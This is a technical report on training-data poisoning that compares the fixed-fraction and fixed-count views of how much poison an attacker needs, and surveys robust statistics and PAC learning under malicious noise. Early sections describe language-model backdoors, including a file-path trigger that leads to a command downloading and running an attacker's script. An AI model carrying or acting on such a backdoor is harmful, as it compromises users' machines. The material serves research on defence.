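# How much poisoned training data an attacker needs: fixed fractions and fixed counts

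## What data poisoning is and how its amount is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The model learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules, so anyone who can insert or alter training examples has some influence over what it later does. It is harder to say how much influence a given amount of poison gives an attacker, and the growth of training sets has made this a practical question. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned from 8 million web pages, according to its developer, OpenAI. The pool of text behind a more recent open model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), holds 9.97 billion documents, over a thousand times as many. If some number of planted pages would have been enough to corrupt the smaller collection, would an attacker need a thousand times that number to corrupt the larger one?

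### Attacks and their goals

A language model's training data, or corpus, consists of documents such as web pages, academic papers and files of computer code. Developers use most of it in pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. They then adjust the model on smaller, more selective datasets in a phase called fine-tuning. An attacker may target either phase, but pretraining is more exposed because so much of its text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "data poisoning" only for attacks made through the training examples, and "model poisoning" for direct tampering with the model's parameters.

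Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. For example, an attacker may only want to make a spam filter useless to its owner by causing it to block legitimate mail. NIST calls this availability poisoning. This report uses the term untargeted damage, meaning a loss of quality on ordinary inputs.

Other attackers want to change the model's behaviour on inputs they choose, with no visible change elsewhere. The most common version is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular string or feature, the trigger, is in the input. In image classifiers, the trigger can be a small patch that makes the classifier give the attacker's label to any picture containing it. In language models, it is often a string that nobody would type by accident, but it can also be something ordinary. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026)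 use as the trigger any file path that contains the name of the AI company Anthropic. They try to make the model produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script on the user's machine.

These goals call for different yardsticks. Untargeted damage shows up in the standard performance figures that developers watch anyway. One way to put a number on it is through perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, train a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean one, and take the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

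$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1.$$

A backdoor can leave Δ at zero, since ordinary test prompts don't contain the trigger. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour.

That rate depends on what counts as a success. Language models produce their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can set off the backdoor on one try and not on the next. Hu and colleagues report the success rate per try, but also a more generous rate that counts a prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once in 32 tries. If each try has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The more generous rate is useful for judging an attacker who gets many tries and needs only one success, but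 it isn't comparable with a per-try rate from another paper.

### Counts and fractions

Let m be the poison count, the number of poisoned documents in the training data, and let n be the corpus size, the number of documents in total. The contamination fraction is then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{n}.$$

Experimental papers usually call ε the poisoning rate. The total n includes the poisoned documents. An attacker who alters existing documents leaves n unchanged, while one who adds m documents to N clean ones gets ε = m/(N + m). The difference is tiny at the fractions that matter for language models. Altering 1,000 of a million documents gives a rate of 0.1%, and adding 1,000 to a million clean ones gives 0.0999%.

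For a single corpus, the poisoned count m and the poisoned fraction ε give the same information, but the same count is a smaller fraction of a larger corpus.

| | Corpus of 1 million documents | Corpus of 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents needed for ε = 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| ε produced by 250 poisoned documents | 0.025% | 0.000025% |

In the first row, an attacker who must hold a fixed fraction needs a thousand documents in the first case, which one determined person could write, and a million in the second. In the second row, the attacker needs the same number of documents in both cases, so the fraction falls by a factor of a thousand. A paper that reports only "0.1% poison" or only "250 documents" therefore omits n, which the reader also needs.

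The count m includes only poisoned documents that reach the training data, which may be far fewer than the attacker wrote. Crawlers miss pages, and developers filter out much of what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a probability p that a planted text ends up in the final corpus, so an attacker who wants m poisoned documents there has to attempt about m/p pages. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, getting 250 documents into the corpus requires 250,000 attempts. Developers also often repeat their better sources during training, so a model may see the same poisoned document several times. The Olmo 3 pool contains 21.4 million documents from a collection of mathematical web pages, and the training mix contains 95.5 million, so a poisoned page in that collection would appear four or five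 times on average. That page adds one to m if the experimenter counts distinct documents, or about four and a half if the experimenter counts appearances.

### Documents, tokens and gradient steps

Language models read text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and many papers state corpus size and contamination fraction in tokens rather than documents. The choice of unit can change ε because documents vary widely in length. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that PDF files make up 9% of the documents and 27% of the tokens in a collection of German academic web pages. Scientific PDFs make up about 2% of the documents in the Olmo 3 training mix and 13.6% of its tokens, so an attacker who controlled all of them would have a contamination fraction of 2% or nearly 14%, depending on the unit.

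The discrepancy can also go the other way. The planted texts that Graf and colleagues study are comments under web pages, with an average length of 37.5 words. If one is posted under a 1,000-word article, the corpus gains a poisoned document, but less than 4% of the words in that document are poison. An attacker who is sure of getting only one page into the training data can also add more poisoned text by making the page bigger, as Anthropic points out. The number of poisoned documents is therefore a poor measure of the volume of poison unless their length is also reported.

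Some papers measure poison in tokens and others in documents. Halder and colleagues define their poison rate over tokens, and Hu and colleagues limit their attacker to 0.1% of the corpus's tokens. Graf and colleagues use a "token poison rate" when they train models and a number of documents when they estimate how many pages an attacker must poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, count documents. Their poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Documents in the Olmo 3 mix have a similar average length, about 1,500 tokens, so the token and document versions of ε nearly agree for poisoned documents of this length.

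Even the token count of a fixed text varies somewhat with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The Olmo 3 developers count 5.93 trillion tokens in their training mix. *SwaFlow* (2026) gives 6.35 trillion for the same mix under another tokenizer, though part of the gap arises because *SwaFlow* skipped a deduplication step. This 7 per cent difference is too small to matter when comparing amounts that differ by factors of a thousand. Training data has also grown since GPT-2 when measured in tokens, from 9.05 billion in an open re-creation of GPT-2's data (*YuriiFormer*, 2026) to 9.31 trillion in the Olmo 3 pool.

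The third unit is the gradient step. At each step, the training program takes a large batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to predict that batch better. Document boundaries have no special role in this. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the developers join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens, so one window may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Each batch holds many windows. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on batches of 4 million tokens, enough for about 2,600 average documents, and needed nearly 1.5 million steps to get through its corpus.

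If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through that run, almost every one lands in its own batch, so the model takes about 250 steps that involve any poison. At ε = 0.1%, the corpus of 3.87 billion documents contains 3.87 million poisoned ones, or two or three in a typical batch. Adding more poisoned documents can't raise the number of poisoned steps above the run's total of one and a half million. The order of the data also matters, because 250 poisoned documents packed into a single batch would directly affect only one step. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. If they are right, m matters in part because it is usually a proxy for the number of poisoned steps.

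### Why the corpus grows with the model

The distinction between the fraction ε and the count m would matter less if developers trained every model on the same amount of text, and for a while they more or less did. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest models of the time, and most of them, from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) When the training set size n is fixed, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data needs the same number of documents for a small model as for a large one, so an experiment across model sizes cannot distinguish a fixed ε from a fixed m.

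Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this was a poor use of computing power. Training compute is roughly proportional to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. Earlier guidance was to use a tenfold increase in compute mostly for size, making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. After training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion, so ten times the compute would allow a little over three times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Training at about that ratio is now called "Chinchilla-optimal".

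If an attacker needs to poison a fixed fraction of the training data, the rule means that larger models require more poisoned documents. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 600 million parameters is trained on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues use. The same percentage takes about 155,000 documents at 13 billion parameters and over 800,000 at Chinchilla's own size. Souly and colleagues and Anthropic both object to the fixed-percentage assumption because it leads experimenters to study volumes of poison that no real attacker is likely to produce.

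The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is more a convention for experiments than a description of current practice. It minimises training loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. The research group Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3-70B and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B. Within one family, the corpus may not grow with the model. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were both trained on 2 trillion tokens. Across generations, however, corpora have grown enormously, and n is what matters to the attacker, whatever the developers' reason for increasing it.

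### Two hypotheses

Let m\* be the smallest poison count at which an attack reaches some stated level of success, for instance an attack success rate of 90%. The first hypothesis is that success depends on ε. There is then a critical fraction ε\*, and

$$m^* = \varepsilon^* n,$$

so a corpus a thousand times larger takes a thousand times more poison. The second is that success depends on m. In that case m\* is a constant, and the attacker can ignore n. Intermediate cases are possible. If m\* grew as the square root of n, the thousandfold corpus would call for about 32 times as much poison, which is neither the same effort nor a hopeless one.

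People have long described attacks in terms that assume the first hypothesis. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. A year later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Homeopathic Learning* that researchers usually describe the strength of a backdoor attack by the fraction of data it needs. This convention is not evidence for the hypothesis. An experiment that finds an attack working at 0.1% on one corpus is compatible with both hypotheses. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary n while holding m or ε fixed, preferably at a fixed model size, because larger models may learn more from each example, which could mask an effect of dilution.

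Both hypotheses could also be true, of different attackers. Someone who wants untargeted damage has to counteract the whole corpus, since every clean document helps the model handle ordinary inputs, and it would be surprising if a thousand times more clean documents made no difference. Clean data counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger much less, because hardly any clean document contains the trigger, so even a large clean corpus carries little information about how the model should respond to it. A trigger that often appears in clean text, as some file paths do, would presumably fall somewhere in between.

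## Huber's contamination model and the breakdown point

The habit of stating the amount of bad data as a fraction comes from robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when some observations are wrong. The field's standard model dates from 1964, when the statistician Peter Huber supposed that observations come from a mixture of two distributions,

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

P is the distribution the analyst assumes, for example a normal distribution of measurement errors around a true value, and Q can be any distribution. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, applies the formula to each observation, which is good with probability 1 − ε and may be anything with probability ε. Since nobody knows Q, a guarantee has to hold for the worst possible Q, which statisticians often describe as chosen by an adversary.

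In this model ε is a probability, so the number of bad observations varies a little from sample to sample. With ε = 2.5% and 10,000 observations, the number averages 250, with a standard deviation of about 16. In large samples, defining ε as the actual share m/n instead makes little difference.

### Why statisticians used a fraction

Statisticians at the time worried mostly about gross errors, such as wrong decimal points and copying mistakes. Hampel collected estimates of how common these were. Engineering data typically contained about 10% "wild shots", a spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule, and mentioned one exception, a set of about 3,000 industrial data points with nothing visibly wrong.

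These errors are accidents that could happen to any observation, so a laboratory that takes ten times as many readings should expect about ten times as many mistakes. ε describes the quality of the laboratory's procedures, regardless of the dataset's size. Even a small ε does harm. If 10% of observations come from a normal distribution with three times the usual spread, the sample mean loses about 30% of its efficiency, so 100 observations give only about as much precision as 70 would at full efficiency.

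The amount of poisoned data an attacker produces has no such link to n. Someone who has written 250 poisoned pages doesn't write more because a developer crawls more of the web. The fraction is still a sensible measure for some attackers, such as one who controls a fixed share of the people labelling the data, but a claim that an attacker has this kind of access needs its own evidence.

### The breakdown point

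Hampel defined the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, making it worthless. It first appeared in a 1968 thesis and then, slightly altered, in Hampel (1971), *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. Both versions describe the limit of an infinitely large sample. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, defends that choice by arguing that well-interpreted limits are more informative than definitions for particular sample sizes. However, a breakdown point defined this way can only express contamination as a fraction, because any fixed number of bad observations is a share of zero in an infinite sample.

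Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the version for finite samples, which they credit to Donoho (1982) and to Donoho and Huber (1983). For an estimator T and a sample x of n observations, it is

$$\varepsilon^*(T,x)=\frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{m:\ \sup_{x'}|T(x')-T(x)|=\infty\Big\},$$

where x′ ranges over all samples that keep at least n − m of the original observations.

A small dataset in Hampel's survey illustrates this. It comes from a 1905 comparison of two sleeping drugs and gives the difference in extra sleep for each of ten patients. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.3. If a clerk drops the decimal point from the 4.6, the mean rises to 5.72 and the median stays at 1.3. An adversary can give the mean any value by changing that one entry further, so the mean's breakdown point here is 1/10. Replacing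 the four smallest values with enormous ones raises the median only to 3.5, halfway between the two largest original values. The adversary must replace five values to move the median without limit.

For a sample of n points, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n and the median has one of ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, or about a half. Some texts instead report the largest corrupted fraction that leaves the estimate bounded. Loh (2025) uses this convention in *Short course on robust statistics*, which gives 0 for the mean and just under a half for the median.

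A fraction is the natural way to report the median's breakdown point, since it stays near 50% while the corresponding count grows with the sample. A count suits the mean better, because one corrupted point is enough to break it down at every sample size, and the fraction shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

That result depends on the outlier being unbounded. To move the mean of a billion observations by 1, a single altered value has to change by a billion. If the analyst first clips every value to lie between −B and B, one altered observation can move the mean by at most 2B/n, and m of them by at most 2Bm/n, which is 2Bε. The adversary then has to alter a fixed fraction of the observations to shift the mean by a given amount.

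### How far the median moves

The four bad values in the sleep data nearly tripled the median, though they didn't break it. The breakdown point doesn't measure this kind of damage, so Huber also asked how far an estimate can move at a given ε.

Take P to be a standard normal distribution, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Φ(b) be the share of it that lies below b. The worst thing an adversary can do to the median is to put all the bad observations far out on one side, say the right. The good observations then have to supply everything below the median b, so

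$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12,\qquad b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

At ε = 10% this gives b ≈ 0.14 standard deviations. At 40%, b is almost 1, and it goes to infinity as ε approaches 50%. For small ε, b is close to 1.25ε.

In the table, the number of bad observations stays at 250 as the sample size n grows. The table also gives the median's standard error on clean data, about 1.25/√n.

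| Sample size n | ε for 250 bad points | Largest shift in the median | Standard error of the median | Bad points needed for a shift of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.03 | 0.0125 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 0.0003 | 0.00125 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 0.0000003 | 0.00004 | 100 million |

In this case, adding clean data dilutes the effect of the 250 bad observations. They can shift the median by two and a half standard errors when there are 10,000 observations in total, but by less than 1% of a standard error when there are a billion.

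The amount of poison needed also depends on the adversary's goal. Shifting the median by a fixed amount takes a fixed fraction of the data. But an adversary might be satisfied with shifting it as much as sampling error typically does, which requires 1.25m/n to equal 1.25/√n, so m = √n. That is 100 bad observations in 10,000, and about 32,000 in a billion. A single bad observation can ruin an unclipped mean at any sample size. All three scaling laws hold for the same data and the same model of contamination, so the amount needed can't be stated without specifying the estimator and the harm. A count is the right unit when the effect of one bad observation doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and a fraction is right when that effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

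### The error floor

*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) credits Huber with showing that the median has the smallest possible worst-case shift among estimators that move along with the data when someone adds a constant to every observation. No estimator of this kind can therefore avoid the shift altogether.

A related argument in Loh's notes covers all estimators. Two normal distributions whose centres are a distance ε apart overlap so much that an adversary can contaminate each of them into the same third distribution G, by adding bad observations wherever the other distribution is the more likely source. The analyst sees data from G in either case and can't tell which centre is the true one, so any estimate is at least ε/2 away from one of them. Collecting more data only gives the analyst a more precise picture of G. At ε = 10% the argument still works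 for centres up to 0.28 apart, twice the median's worst shift.

So under a fixed fraction there is an error floor of order ε, and no amount of data removes it. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) writes the median's squared error in a form that covers fractions and counts alike. With m contaminated points, and m/n below a fifth, it is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{m^2}{n^2}.$$

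The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second term stays at ε² if m grows in proportion to n, but if m is fixed, it shrinks to zero faster than the first. In language models, the closest counterpart to this constant error would be a loss of quality on clean text that persists as the corpus grows and the poisoned share stays the same.

The floor also requires an adversary who can choose where the bad observations go. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) describes a weaker adversary in linear regression, whose errors can't depend on the inputs. An analyst can then converge on the true line even if most of the observations are corrupt, because the errors can't be arranged to fit a different line.

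### Many dimensions

Machine learning data have many coordinates, and the obvious way to extend the median to them is to take the median of each coordinate separately. An adversary can then shift every coordinate at once by putting all the bad points far out along the diagonal, which moves the estimate a total distance of about 1.25ε√d in d dimensions. With ε = 1% and 10,000 coordinates, that is about 1.3, although no single coordinate has moved by more than 0.013. This estimator still has a high breakdown point, as *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) points out, so the breakdown point alone is a poor guide to the estimator's error here.

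The Tukey median, long known to statisticians, does better. Every flat surface through a point divides the data in two, and each point can be scored by the smallest share of the data that any such surface leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the highest score. Its error is of order ε + √(d/n), so the part due to the adversary doesn't grow with the dimension. But the computing time grows like n^(d−1), so a hundred points in ten dimensions would take something like 10¹⁸ operations.

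Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way round this. Loh describes an algorithm of theirs that starts from the plain mean and relies on the fact that bad points can't move it far without leaving a trace in the variance. Suppose 1% of the points are to shift the mean by 1 in some direction. They have to lie about 100 units out, and they then add about 100 to the variance in that direction, where clean data would have a variance of 1. The algorithm works as follows:

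1. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the data, starting from equal weights.
2. If no direction has a suspiciously large variance, stop and report the mean.
3. Otherwise, take the direction with the largest variance and score each point by its squared distance from the mean along it.
4. Reduce the weights in proportion to the scores, so that the worst point drops out entirely, and start again.

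For contaminated normal data, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε), slightly above the floor and independent of the dimension d, provided the sample size is at least of order d log d. One bad point can ruin the ordinary mean, but after filtering, the error grows only roughly in proportion to ε. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) followed with versions meant for practical use. Chen, Gao and Ren's *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) showed how the best achievable error depends on ε in other problems, including density estimation and sparse regression.

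### What the adversary can do and see

Huber's adversary only adds points, but other adversaries can delete good points or replace them with bad ones. If the good data follow a standard normal distribution, adding bad points that make up 10% of the data shifts the median by 0.14, as before. Deleting the lowest 10% of the good points shifts it by 0.13. Moving 10% of the points from the far left to the far right combines both effects and shifts it by 0.25.

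A factor of about two is typical of simple problems. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. They found that, up to a constant factor, handling replacement at ε never takes more data than handling additions at 2ε. They also found that the required sample size can jump sharply when ε rises only slightly, and that a test designed for slightly too small an ε can fail completely, so a rough estimate of ε may be of little use.

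Adversaries also differ in what they know. An oblivious adversary must choose a corruption before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive one sees the sample first. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages is closer to oblivious, because they know roughly what the web contains but not which other pages will end up in the corpus.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, conjectured that adaptive and oblivious adversaries are equivalent, and Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it in a certain sense. They start with any algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary, let the adaptive adversary corrupt a much larger sample, and run the algorithm on a random subsample. The adaptive adversary has seen all the data but doesn't know which points the algorithm will use, so it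 loses most of its advantage. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness.

Their proof, however, requires a sample of order n⁴ where the original algorithm needed n, so an algorithm that runs on 1,000 observations would need about a trillion. The required sample size also depends on the logarithm of the number of possible values an observation can take. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They constructed a class of distributions, on an unlimited set of values, that an analyst can learn despite an oblivious adversary who adds points, but can't learn at all if that adversary sees the sample. They call the example somewhat contrived.

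In more ordinary problems, the advantage of seeing the sample ranges from almost nothing to substantial. For choosing between two known distributions, Vallinayagam and colleagues found that seeing the sample helps the adversary no more than an arbitrarily small percentage increase in ε would. For testing whether a high-dimensional normal distribution has mean zero, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues proved in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) that, in some cases, a task that takes n observations against the oblivious adversary takes about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. For example, 1,000 observations would become about 10,000. They also give evidence that this gap disappears if the analyst is limited to algorithms that run in reasonable time.

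Blanc and Valiant's example of a gap is particularly relevant to the choice between fractions and counts. An analyst draws values at random from an unknown set, all equally likely, and estimates the set's size from how often values repeat. Repeats are rarer in larger sets. If the set has a trillion members, ten million draws will contain only about 50 repeated pairs. An adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, can delete one member of each pair, and those 50 deletions make the data look as if they came from a vastly larger set. An oblivious adversary with the same budget can't do this, because it can't know in advance which values will repeat. If the set were a hundred times as large, the analyst would need ten times as many draws to get the same 50 pairs, but the adaptive adversary would still need only 50 deletions.

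## Learning with malicious noise

The median estimates a single number, but a spam filter needs a rule for sorting new messages. Computer scientists have studied separately how much bad data an algorithm can withstand when learning such a rule. They mostly use a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

In PAC learning, an unknown rule gives every possible input a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The learner is an algorithm that receives a class of candidate rules, which includes the true one, and n labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. It outputs a hypothesis, which is its estimate of the rule. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from D. The learner succeeds if this error is below a target α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky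 sample. It must succeed for every rule in the class and, in the standard version, for every D.

With clean data, the learner can reach any error α above zero if it gets enough examples. It needs roughly d/α examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as much data.

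### Malicious errors

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, added an adversary. Each example the learner receives is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, the adversary chooses both its input and its label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state. This model is close to Huber's mixture for labelled examples, with the malicious noise rate η in place of ε, except that the adversary can react to what has happened so far. A sample of n examples contains about ηn poisoned ones.

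Valiant suspected that learning was feasible only at very low error rates. Kearns and Li proved this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993. They were thinking more of faulty teachers and broken transmission equipment than of attackers. They assumed worst-case errors because they saw little reason to assume that real errors have a convenient form.

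### The limit on the noise rate

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below α if η is α/(1+α) or more. Their proof has separate sources of positive and negative examples. With a single source, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take two rules from the class, A and B, that agree on some input v and disagree on another input u. Say that A labels u as spam and B labels it as legitimate.
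2. Let D produce u with probability α and v with probability 1 − α.
3. If A is true, the adversary always supplies u with the label "legitimate". If B is true, it always supplies u with the label "spam".
4. When A is true, the learner sees u as spam with probability (1 − η)α and u as legitimate with probability η. When B is true, these two probabilities swap.
5. If they are equal, the data look the same under both rules:

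$$\eta=(1-\eta)\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

6. The hypothesis has to give u one label or the other, and under one of the two rules that label is wrong, which makes the error α. Since the learner can't tell A from B, it fails at least half the time under one of them.

If η is above this value, the adversary can lower the effective rate to it by supplying clean examples part of the time.

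For α = 10%, the limit is 9.1%. In a sample of 11,000 examples, about 10,000 are then clean, and about 1,000 of those are copies of u with the right label. The other 1,000 examples are poisoned copies of u with the wrong label. A sample a thousand times larger would contain about a million copies of u with each label, and the learner would still have no way to choose between the labels. For α = 1%, the limit is 0.99%, and at small error rates it is nearly equal to α. Conversely, the same argument shows that the lowest error a learner can guarantee at a known noise rate η is η/(1 − η).

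The poisoned examples in this proof are far fewer than the clean ones, because the attacker only needs as many as there are clean examples of the one input on which the rules disagree.

### What learners can achieve

Kearns and Li also showed that a simple method comes within a constant factor of the limit. The learner takes a large sample and picks any rule in the class that disagrees with at most a fraction α/2 of the examples. This works whenever η is below α/4. The true rule disagrees only with poisoned examples, so if α is 10%, it disagrees with at most 2.5% of the sample on average. A rule whose real error is 10% or more disagrees with at least 7.5% on average, so the 5% threshold separates the two. If the class contains a million rules and δ is 1%, their proof uses about 4,600 positive examples and as many negative ones.

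A learner needs more data as η approaches the limit of α/(1+α). In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved that if η is below the limit by a gap Δ, any learner needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. For α = 10%, this is about 1,000 + 100d examples at a gap of one percentage point, and about 100,000 + 1,000d at a gap of a tenth of a point.

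Computing time is often the bigger obstacle, since finding a rule with few disagreements may mean trying a huge number of rules. Kearns and Li gave a general way around this problem for any class that has an efficient learner for clean data. If that learner needs s examples, they run it on many fresh samples of that size, so that at least one is likely to contain no poison, and then use another sample to pick the best hypothesis. The method tolerates a noise rate of order (ln s)/s. With s = 1,000, that is about 0.7%, or seven poisoned examples in a typical run. About one run in a thousand is clean. But s is at least of order d/α, so for a rich class the tolerated rate is far below the limit.

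Kearns and Li did much better for some classes. They found an efficient learner that tolerates noise of order α when the label depends only on how many of the input's yes-or-no features are present. For rules that require a particular combination of features, they showed that an efficient learner that came close to the limit, using a hypothesis of the same form, would also yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a much-studied hard optimisation problem.

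### Hypotheses that toss coins

The last step of the proof assumes that the hypothesis always gives u the same label. A hypothesis that labels u by tossing a fair coin each time is wrong on u half the time under either rule, so its error is α/2. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that even with coin tosses, no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η). They came close to this bound only with samples larger than the set of possible inputs. With samples of reasonable size, they achieved an error of six sevenths of η/(1 − η).

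It took until 2026 to close the gap. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gives a learner whose error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\beta$$

after on the order of d/β² examples, where β is an excess that the analyst can make as small as desired. Its hypothesis is a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven rules from the class. At a target error of 10%, a learner of this kind can withstand a noise rate of up to 16.7%, compared with 9.1% for a learner that has to commit to fixed labels. Blanc adds that coin tosses are essential only when single inputs turn up again and again. If no input has appreciable probability, the random hypothesis can be turned into a fixed one with about the same error. In either case the achievable error remains roughly proportional to η.

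### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace only a random subset of the examples. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999, journal version 2002), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz let the adversary see the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples is still about ηn.

This roughly doubles the error the adversary can force. Suppose that η is 5% and the sample has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are copies of u. The adversary relabels 500 of the copies, which leaves 500 with each label, and a learner that must pick one label for u risks an error of 10%. A malicious adversary with 500 examples can't choose which clean examples they replace. It can therefore produce a tie only if u makes up about 5.3% of the clean data.

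Bshouty and colleagues showed that a learner can also achieve an error rate of 2η by choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements. The true rule disagrees with at most 5% of the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule does too. In the worst case, all those disagreements are with clean examples, and the chosen rule is also wrong about every example the adversary removed, which adds another 5%.

Blanc also worked out how much randomization helps under malicious noise. The amount depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of inputs. A trustworthy collection of unlabelled inputs is enough to meet this condition.

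| Adversary | Lowest error with fixed labels | Lowest error with coin tosses | Both at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty, D unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty, D known | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

The gap between the two adversaries can be much larger for algorithms that have to run in reasonable time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that the gap stays small if the learner must work for every distribution. An efficient learner with error α under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient one with error of about α(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. If the distribution is known, there is no such conversion in general. Assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography, they constructed classes that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at a malicious noise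 rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy at a nasty noise rate of η/1,000. The result holds for any other constant in place of 1,000.

An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages can't choose which of other people's pages are removed from the corpus, so malicious noise describes this attacker better than nasty noise does. Nasty noise fits an insider who can edit a finished dataset.

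### Efficient learning of halfspaces

Much of the work on efficient algorithms concerns halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and gives one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. A simple spam filter that gives every word a score works this way. Finding a halfspace that fits clean data is easy, but finding the one that disagrees with the fewest labels in noisy data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in the worst case.

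Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, traces how the tolerated noise rate rose. Kearns and Li's efficient method tolerates a rate of order α/d, where d is the number of features. For α = 10% and a thousand features, that is roughly 0.01%. Later researchers did better by assuming more about the inputs. For log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal and the exponential, *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) reached order α, which is the best possible, up to a constant factor, without further assumptions.

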